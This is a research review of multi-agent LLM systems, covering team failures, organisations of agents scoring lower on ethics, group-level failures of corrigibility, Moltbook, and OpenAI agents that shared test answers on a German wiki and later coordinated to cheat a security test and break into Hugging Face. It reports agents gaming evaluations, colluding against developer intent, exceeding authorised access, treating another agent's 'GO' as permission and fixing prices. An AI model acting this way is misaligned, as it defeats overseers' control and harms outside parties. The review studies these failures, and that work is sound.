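*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 ways teams fail and sorts them into three groups. Some failures come from the specification, as when a subtask omits a requirement of the whole job. Others come from agents working at cross purposes, and the rest from poorly checked results. A better model may avoid some of these failures, but a subagent can't meet a requirement it wasn't given.

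### Teams of stronger models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) repeats several of these comparisons with newer models. In one experiment, 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Other agents worked separately, each on a part of the code assigned by Anthropic. The coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

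About half of the 266 flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the area that both groups searched, the coordinated agents found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about 3, which Anthropic considers comparable. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although their instructions were identical. This is good evidence that roles can arise in a working team, but weak evidence that they made the team more productive.

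When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 AI agents to build a computer game together, all the games were bad. Telling the agents which teams to form or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. In the groups of 80, agents running on the two oldest models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Agents running on two newer models mostly avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the most recent model, both shared code widely and got most of their changes accepted.

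Anthropic also tested whether groups could pool what their members knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and each agent had only some of the facts that favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This fits Tran and Kiela's argument that messages lose information. A single agent may not be better in practice, however, because sometimes nobody can put all the facts in one place.

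### Good conduct in the members and in the group

One might expect a team to refuse to do something harmful if every member would refuse. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving 12 tasks both to single agents and to organisations running on the same model.

Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending, and paid a $335 million settlement. In the organisations, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and wrote a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to imagine the discussion before writing.

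The other two tasks were software projects. One was a program to recommend news, where false stories attracted more views. The other was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divided each job among programmers, who approved each other's work.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better for the client but worse by the ethical standards that Anthropic publishes for its models. In the consulting jobs, part of the gap in ethics was due to single agents refusing more often. But when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the single agents' proposals still scored 2.27 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.92 points when refusals were included.

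Because an AI model did the scoring, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the organisations' proposals 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations, about half of what the AI grader found. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but the AI grader may have exaggerated its size.

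The records suggest two causes. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, usually did not consider them. Second, the objections did not spread. Some agents ignored a colleague's concerns and then left that colleague out of later emails. In one run of the news project, a programmer wrote a plan that maximised misinformation, and a colleague who had written a more balanced plan approved it without comment.

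Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower the organisations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Recommending news | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
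| Treating sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

The gap between organisations and single agents nearly vanished in two of the three settings, so it isn't an inevitable result of working in groups. In the news project, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in an organisation, but the gap was the same for both models. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. One scored poorly for ethics even alone, and the other often failed to send its emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the organisation and found that its structure had only small effects.

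### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many properties that matter for safety do not carry over from individual agents to a group. One of the recent incidents, in July 2026, involved OpenAI agents that used each other's findings.

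Some properties of individual agents carry over to the team. If no member ever sends a customer's data outside the company, and the group can act only through its members, then the group never does either. Properties that depend on a total or a combination may not carry over. If ten agents may each spend up to £1,000 without asking, they can together spend £10,000 on one project, and none will have broken its rule. Similarly, a dangerous job can consist of parts that each look harmless to the agent doing them.

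Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can be corrigible individually but not collectively. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A group could fail to be corrigible if every agent stops when an operator tells it to, but also routinely restarts any other agent that has stopped. An operator who tested one agent alone would find that it obeys, but stopping the agents one at a time might leave the group running.

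This argument doesn't show that groups are usually less safe than their members. An orchestrator that checks results can make a group safer, and with Opus 4.5, an organisation can come close to matching a well-behaved single agent. But testing the members alone can't show whether the group is more or less safe than they are.

### Sensible choices and poor results

Agents can also harm each other without any organisation. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied social dilemmas, in which each player does better by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is. In one of their three games, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a common fund. The fund doubles, and everyone gets an equal share:

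payoff = 2 × (number of contributors) / (number of players) + 1 if the player contributed nothing

If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units, and if nobody does, each gets 1. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.5 in a group of 4, or about 0.03 in a group of 64. Keeping the unit is always better for the individual, and the incentive to keep it grows with group size.

Willis and colleagues asked three language models to describe a selfish or public-spirited strategy for each game and then turn it into a program. These fixed programs played the games, and no language model was used during play, so running groups of up to 256 took little compute. The players were anonymous and couldn't communicate, but they could respond to how many others had cooperated before.

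In a further simulation, 512 users chose a model and an attitude for their programs, and tended to copy users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up poorer, probably because a selfish program always earns more than a cooperative one facing the same opponents. But in a group of four, a cooperative program will sometimes meet three others like it and do very well, so users may copy it. In a group of 64, the mix of programs varies less from group to group, so cooperative programs rarely have such an advantage.

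Anthropic saw a similar failure with actual language model agents. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and could not otherwise coordinate, they flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Nobody in these groups wanted the poor result, and attributing that goal to the group would explain nothing that the members' own goals don't. An experimenter could confirm this in the game with the common fund by having the fund multiply contributions by 5 in a group of 4, so that each player gets back 1.25 for every unit they contribute. Players who wanted only their own payoff would then start contributing, while a group aiming for the poor result would not. The original failure is also evidence against a collective agent that wants the highest total, because a single agent with that goal would have made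 every player contribute every time.

It is harder to tell whether Shen's organisations have goals of their own. An observer might predict their proposals fairly well by treating each organisation as one agent that wants profit and cares little about ethics, although the same model is more scrupulous when it works alone. When members stopped writing to a colleague who objected, the organisation seemed to be working around an obstacle. But the client had already asked for profit, and the members' narrow jobs can explain why they neglected everything else. An experimenter could test this explanation by writing the ethical limits into every subtask. If the proposals then became as careful as a single agent's, dividing the work had removed an ethical constraint without giving the organisation a new goal.

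Price-fixing comes closer to a joint aim. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Treating the sellers as one monopolist might predict their prices well, but each seller also had its own reason to keep prices high. A better test of a joint aim would be to pay one seller a bonus for undercutting the rest, and see whether the others followed its price down or acted together to make it raise its price again.

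## AI agents observed on Moltbook and on a public wiki

In the team comparisons, a researcher or developer chose the agents and their work. In 2026, two large groups of AI agents formed without anyone organising them into teams. One gathered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where each agent did what its owner had set it up to do. The other found a little-used German wiki and exchanged answers to a test there. The two cases give some idea of how much organisation comes from size and contact alone, and how much depends on a common purpose.

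### How many agents were on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts, comment and vote, while people may only watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts an agent every few hours to check the site and decide whether to write anything. Each owner chooses the underlying model and describes the agent's personality in a file.

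Within weeks of its launch, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled these accounts, an average of 88 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 agents had posted or commented by 6 October, producing about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week, soon after the launch, but the number active each week later fell by more than 90%.

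The number of comments is a poor measure of how much the agents talked to each other, because a few accounts wrote many of the comments. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, counted 1.84 million comments up to 8 February, and two accounts wrote nearly a fifth of them. In De Marzo and colleagues' longer record, the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded held about half of the stored comments.

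### Positions in the network

Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Molt Dynamics*, looked for roles among 90,704 agents that were active in the first three weeks. They described each agent by five measures of its place in the network of replies, such as how many replies it sent and received. They then used a clustering program to group agents with similar measures. The groups were most distinct when there were six, three of which were tiny.

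| Group | Agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 84,822 | 93.5% |
| Active contributors | 4,482 | 4.9% |
| Connectors | 1,322 | 1.5% |
| The three smallest groups together | 78 | 0.1% |

The groups' silhouette score, which compares how close each agent is to its own group and to the nearest other group, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. This suggests very distinct groups, but the score is an average over all agents, so the huge inactive group dominates it. If the inactive agents averaged 0.97, the rest could average just 0.1 and the overall score would be 0.91. Yee and Sharma acknowledge this problem and interpret the result mainly as a small, busy core with a large, quiet periphery.

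Grouping the agents by 42 features, which also covered what they wrote and when, lowered the score to 0.45. A simpler classification labelled 91% of agents as generalists. The six groups therefore reflect how connected the agents were and provide little evidence of what work they did. An agent that writes a lot will tend to get more replies, even if it writes the same sort of thing as everyone else. The agents may also have differed before they met, because their owners chose different models and personalities. The data don't record which model each agent used.

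Agents holding the same position over time would be better evidence of roles. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day by how much attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day.

### Contact without much influence

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learned from the votes they received. They compared ten consecutive posts by an agent with its next ten, to see whether the later posts moved towards the most popular earlier ones and away from the least popular. The shift was no larger than the one they measured after shuffling the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make the commenter's next 20 posts more like it, either. Finally, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments,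 but only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

Yee and Sharma found 10,323 cases of something spreading between agents, but 10,000 were phrases. A two-word phrase could count if five agents used it, and agents running the same model might well arrive at it independently. Only six cases involved habits such as a formatting style.

*MoltNet* (2026) cites a study in which agents were more likely to warn against unsafe behaviour when replying to posts with instructions that others could carry out. But a model trained to be careful would probably give a person the same warning, so these replies are weak evidence that the agents developed a norm together.

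### Solving problems together

To find joint work, Yee and Sharma searched 60,045 technical discussions for those with at least three agents and five comments that lasted at least half an hour. Only 164 qualified. A program scored each from 0 to 1, and 11 (6.7%) reached 0.5, which counted as success. On average, the 164 discussions scored well below similar ones with only one or two agents.

The scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Up to 0.3 of the score came from the length and technical vocabulary of the comments, and the rest came from including code and tests and from the code being correct. A group that correctly diagnosed a fault in plain English would therefore have failed. Yee and Sharma also point out that the busier discussions may have concerned harder problems. Still, the result does not support the idea that a large population of agents will become good at joint work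 just by being in contact.

### How much people steered the agents

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) notes that activity on the site peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often prompt their agents to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tried to identify these agents by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores above 1. Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

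Timing is an imperfect guide to whether a person is directing an agent, however. An agent will post irregularly if its owner switches the computer off at night, and an agent that posts every four hours may be following detailed orders. Ning Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the overall share. This shows that those accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. De Marzo and colleagues consider it implausible that people controlled most individual interactions, given how many interactions there were.

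The agents' autonomy is most doubtful in the most famous episodes. Yee and Sharma write that agents developed "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion, without human prompting. Ning Li finds that dramatic content of this kind came overwhelmingly from accounts with signs of human involvement. None of the six viral phenomena in that study began with a clearly autonomous agent.

### A wiki that became a message board

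*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents began posting there in late May 2026 and abruptly stopped on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July.

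They were taking a timed test that required each agent to look up information on the web, usually in five rounds. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of over 40 minutes, then only about a minute for a later question. It didn't know the later questions in advance. An agent in the fourth round could therefore help one in the second by writing down what it had been asked and how it had answered.

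The agents shared links, questions, answers and reports of their progress, and asked each other for answers. They also discussed ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had meant them to read the internet but not to write on it. Von Arx and colleagues call this collusion, because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage that their developers had not intended. But the researchers could see only the agents' posts, not the reasoning behind them, and don't know whether the test was part of training or evaluation.

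Murtuza's *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 31.6% of the edits contain the vocabulary that agents used to pass messages to each other. It also describes an agent that sacrificed its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind. This is more striking than sharing a finished answer, which required little sacrifice from the writer, but a general disposition to be helpful could explain it without any group goal.

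The strongest evidence that OpenAI's agents wrote the posts is that OpenAI acknowledged the incident. The other evidence is indirect. The agents said they were OpenAI's, but an agent can use a false name. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reported that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the incident was unrelated to the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only this wiki, although volunteers believed they had found agent activity on at least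 14 sites. OpenAI also promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

### Names that sounded like jobs

Many of the wiki's agents had names that suggested roles, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 and Sector61ScoutJan12. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that newcomers copied words from recent names. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. "Watcher" was common on 17 June, and "Scout" on 20 June. The names are therefore weak evidence that the agents specialised.

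Agents on the wiki could hardly hold lasting roles. De Marzo and colleagues studied the 1,201 names that wrote on pages about the test, and the typical name was active for only about two hours. Names don't correspond exactly to agents, because an agent could rename itself and a few agents shared a generic name. Each agent forgot everything when its run ended, so only the pages could carry information to later agents. No agent took on the job of organising the pages. The wiki had 3,769 pages and no index, and 88% of the pages had no link from any other page. De Marzo and colleagues report no agent that assigned or approved other agents' work.

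The agents' exchange was stigmergy, but it involved little division of labour. They mostly did the same work at different times, with later agents reusing what earlier ones had finished.

De Marzo and colleagues argue that copying also explains where the agents wrote. A page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the agents that joined a page on that list. In their model, an agent starts a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks a random line from the last 100 edits and joins that page. The model predicts that 2.8% of pages will attract at least 20 names, and the actual figure was 3.1%.

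This match doesn't prove that agents ignored what the pages were about. Agents with the same task arrived at about the same time, so a busy page probably concerned a task that many newcomers also had. The evidence for copying is stronger for terms that agents invented on the wiki. For example, some pages called the fourth round "R4" and others called it "#4". Agents that saw only "#4" on a page wrote "R4" just 5% of the time. The first agents to write on a page could therefore influence which terms later agents used. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes conventions on both the wiki and the larger message board of July 2026, but leaves open whether agents enforced them.

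Murtuza also tested for coordination by checking whether edits made close together on the same page tended to come from different agents. They came from the same agent more often than when the names were shuffled at random. An earlier version of the test seemed to show strong coordination, but only because it left out every pair of edits by the same agent. The corrected result doesn't contradict the exchange of answers, since one agent can use another's note long after its author has left.

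### Contact and common purpose

Moltbook had far more agents than the wiki, and many of them stayed much longer, but the wiki's agents made clearer use of each other's work. One likely reason is that those on the wiki had similar tasks. An answer to the fourth question on the wiki is useful to any agent that will soon face it, while a Moltbook post about cryptocurrency is little use to an agent that writes about philosophy.

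*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a society, whose members pursue their own objectives, from a "coordinated hive-mind", whose members serve only a collective goal. Neither population was a hive-mind in this sense. Moltbook's agents had aims given to them by thousands of different owners, and the wiki's agents had similar aims but no collective goal, because each was taking its own test. Lee and colleagues also argue that a large population doesn't produce complex collective behaviour unless its members interact over time, and most of Moltbook's agents hardly interacted.

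This comparison of two cases is not an experiment, and the cases differ in more than purpose. Moltbook mixed many models and had owners who could intervene, while the wiki's agents apparently came from one company and worked to deadlines. Li and colleagues also looked for lasting changes in what an agent wrote on Moltbook, whereas De Marzo and colleagues looked mainly at an agent's first choices after it arrived on the wiki. An agent that copies whatever page is in front of it could pass the wiki test and still show no lasting change.

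The wiki provides a rough control. On the evening of 18 June, 753 new names appeared, mostly belonging to agents that posted links to a government data set. They had no rounds, deadlines or fellow test-takers to help, and none wrote on the pages about the test. This suggests that access to the wiki was not enough to draw agents into exchanging answers. The evidence is weak, though, because De Marzo and colleagues counted names in this group partly because they were absent from those pages.

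Agents with a common purpose and a shared record may still not develop lasting roles if members keep disappearing. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents that worked together throughout the game each settled into a role that nobody had assigned. An experiment could separate the effects of common purpose and lasting membership by giving groups of agents a shared wiki, assigning them either the same questions or unrelated ones, and running them for either an hour or a week.

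## How OpenAI's agents organised themselves in July 2026

Many of the OpenAI agents that gathered on a message board in July 2026 ran for days, unlike the short-lived agents on the German wiki, and they became much more organised. Within about three days, they had project owners, recruiters, monitors and coordinators that sent out assignments.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs this organisation from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on the same day, 26 August. The accounts agree on the main events, but they are not fully independent because OpenAI drew partly on the outside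 investigation.

### A test that many agents could not pass

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

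OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same internal service, and some discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small, unrepresentative minority of the agents taking the test. Most seem to have been stuck on impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part.

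Nobody told these agents to work together, but their training had prepared them to. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, when one asked whether anyone had a file it was missing. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool and that further training reinforced it. The company rebuilt the software service on 6 July, which erased the messages on the earlier boards, so the agents had to start again, but their model may have kept the habit.

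*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced parts of the incident, gives this explanation some support. When the experimenters added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate, the agents asked others for help much more often. The paper calls this "crude evidence" about training, since instructing agents to collaborate may not have the same effect as training them to.

### The first messages

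The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It concluded that the task was impossible and, at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, posted a short request for ideas. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 16:01. That may have been one of the founder's trial entries, because it had learned how to create them about seven hours before it asked for help. Other agents had started a separate board a few hours before the founder's request, but that board never became as popular.

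Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The founder apparently thought the others had all discovered messaging for themselves, and didn't fully understand its part in inspiring them.

The agents quickly developed conventions for names and replies. They often named themselves after their tasks, so two agents whose names began with 23619 could tell that they were probably working on the same task. Agents started every message with the same two letters, which put messages ahead of the other entries in the list. They then added a word such as "ask", "answer" or "result", and often the name to which others should reply. A name usually referred to the same agent throughout, so an agent could send a question to a particular colleague and expect that colleague to answer. Some agents with identical tasks formed what they called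 "exact task teams".

Other conventions, such as personal mailboxes, took longer to spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for itself because the main list had become very long, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent made one too, apparently without knowing about the first, and received its first message from a colleague five hours after that. Later that morning, a third agent created a mailbox, and within seven minutes a fourth had looked at it and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes. Nobody imposed this convention, and the agents seem to have invented it at least twice in response to the same problem.

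### The founder's successor

Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring would also check how they had found the answer and fail anyone who had cheated. Agents with different tasks therefore shared the aim of finding a general way to make the test accept an answer they had obtained by cheating.

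Their belief was wrong. The paper described such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. *The Crowd in the Machine* treats how well a group coordinates as separate from whether its beliefs are accurate, and here the agents coordinated well over several days to solve a problem that did not exist.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget, so it could keep working for longer. It asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted its findings and the state of its projects. Later that day, the founder was still repeating other agents' experiments.

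The successor soon began to organise the others. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it wrote in its reasoning. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. In the examples that Wijk and colleagues reproduce, the successor suggests a task, says which parts to leave to others and asks for a report. It phrases these messages as requests, using words such as "please take". Nothing in the investigation suggests it could punish an agent that refused. Its influence seems to have come from its notes, its large budget and its willingness to organise.

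Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as it did less and other coordinators did more. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

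Because the sample was only 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Even at the lower figure, the successor's assignments would have reached well over a hundred agents. The hierarchy had more than one level, but other agents made around 90% of the assignments, so the board had many coordinators and no single head.

### Owners, recruiters and monitors

From the evening of 9 July until the intrusion into Hugging Face began, three large projects accounted for most of the activity on the board. All three were attempts to get the test to accept cheating. Agents took responsibility for particular projects or shared files, and called themselves and each other "owners".

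Different agents took different parts of a project to learn how the scoring worked. An agent called 49903 thought of an experiment that would produce a result only after the agent running it had submitted its final answer and ended its run. That agent might fail its task and would never see the result, but the others on the board would. Several agents near the end of their runs tried the experiment on 9 July, and then interest faded.

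The successor revived the project by appointing a series of owners and telling them to recruit agents with little time left. Several attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, a newly recruited volunteer ran an experiment with technical help from at least six other agents, which gave the board part of the information it wanted. One agent had supplied the idea, another had kept the project going, and others had found the volunteer and prepared the experiment. No agent could have done this alone, because the result arrived only after the run that produced it had ended.

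Other agents became monitors. The agents' computers sometimes restarted and lost recent work, and agents on the board wanted to know when this would happen. One agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence, and others soon pointed out that it had been wrong. The successor then assigned the problem to an agent, who made little progress. After two large waves around the night of 10 July, one agent tried and failed to build an automatic monitor. Another, called NEWSIG, took up the work and built one that posted regular signals to the board, so a gap in the signals showed when a restart had happened.

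This is good evidence that the agents divided their labour, as OpenAI also concluded, but weaker evidence that they specialised. A few agents, such as the successor, clearly kept a role for a long time, but neither account measures how long a typical agent stayed with one kind of work.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run, but they didn't run that comparison. The agents never achieved their main aim during the period, and the investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

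### Agents that risked their own tasks

Many of the board's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so recruiters looked for agents that were almost out of time or thought they could no longer pass. An agent that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scoring to disqualify it.

On 9 July, one agent urged another, called 53927, to try something that might crash its computer permanently. Agent 53927 agreed, said it would report back, and sent no more messages. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents expressed concern and then told everyone not to repeat the test. That evening, an agent called for a halt to a different experiment after all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, while no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the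 surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

Some volunteers needed persuading. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. A colleague replied that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the information "saves hundreds". KAM1196A decided to keep its promise, though the investigators aren't sure that it went ahead. Another agent worried about giving up its very large remaining budget. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was "rational".

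Others put their own task first. At the end of its run, 49903 prepared a version of the experiment it had invented, decided the risk to its task was too high, and removed it minutes before submitting.

These agents gave weight to the success of others. Wijk and colleagues found many cases of agents sharing discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and only a few explicit trades. They noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. But most of the volunteers thought they were giving up very little. The scoring did not include the check they feared, so a "poisoned" agent could have passed, and some volunteers gave up more than they knew. We can't tell from their choices what an agent would have sacrificed if it had expected to pass.

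### The turn to Hugging Face

The intrusion grew out of the same projects. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the test worked, and on 9 July the founder had asked whether anyone could get access to a data set there. Agent 38148c found a way in, and early on 11 July it made a second, larger breakthrough. Another agent repeated this and posted the result. A third agent, MARB051, then left its earlier project and set up a place on the board to organise the new work.

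Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all.

The new work also had new coordinators. An agent called JAN183411 made a further breakthrough on the afternoon of 11 July and quickly became one of the most important, though there is no sign that anyone appointed it. It and another leading coordinator, an agent called LILY, assigned others to particular "lanes" of the work. The successor sent some assignments related to the intrusion, but was not a main coordinator and seems to have lost interest when its own line of enquiry failed.

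*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) divides the agents into three tiers. About a dozen made the discoveries, around a hundred reproduced them and made them easier to use, and roughly 700 joined in. Graber argues that agents don't have to copy each other or follow orders for nearly all of them to join within a day. If hundreds of agents are each waiting for a good enough reason to join, one public discovery can give it to all of them at once. Ants in the threshold model can respond to a strong stimulus in the same way.

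Graber proposes testing whether assignments made a difference by comparing agents that arrived in the same hour with the same budget left. If those with assignments from a coordinator joined earlier or more often, the hierarchy mattered. But the published timeline doesn't show which agents received assignments, so nobody outside OpenAI and the investigation can make this comparison.

The agents' written reasoning gives some indication of why they joined. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system tag the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

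| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access or resources that the board could share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment, or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

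The AI system judged that information about the scoring was the main motive for about 60 of them. Most of these agents therefore joined for reasons of their own, and fewer joined because of orders or loyalty to the group. The table may still understate the coordinators' influence. The busiest hour came well before JAN183411 began assigning lanes, and an agent might follow a coordinator's suggestion without mentioning it in its reasoning.

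OpenAI quotes some agents that saw what the board was doing, called it unethical and left. By Graber's count, only 28 of the 684 agents that took part in the intrusion stopped while they were still running.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and tools and could easily spoil each other's work, so they developed a small set of commands. "HOLD" asked others to leave something alone, "GO" gave permission to proceed, "VETO" blocked a proposal and "STOP" ended an activity. In the published examples, the right to use these commands seems to come from owning a file or project more than from general rank.

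The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation. It then announced a countdown so others could object, and restored the file when none did. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

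In another case, an agent asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO" on emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. During the intrusion, JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step. Agents that read the message reasoned that they should respect the hold and wait for permission.

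At other times, the rules failed. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for replies. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its hold. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's constant activity was blocking a shared queue and that it had "ignored our pause requests". An agent that broke a rule might get an angry message, but neither account describes any regular way of punishing it.

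Obedience could also do harm. OpenAI describes an agent that had paused because it recognised that its next action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other had no right to authorise anything outside the board.

Commands of this kind are useful only if agents know who sent them, and on this board anyone could write under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to add digital signatures, which let readers check that a message came from the same sender as earlier ones. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted the keys for these checks, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the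 signature.

### When the coordinators' runs ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the board ended their runs, because the agents had not discussed any approaching limit. The eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the intrusion had all stopped by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply, and the intrusion wound down.

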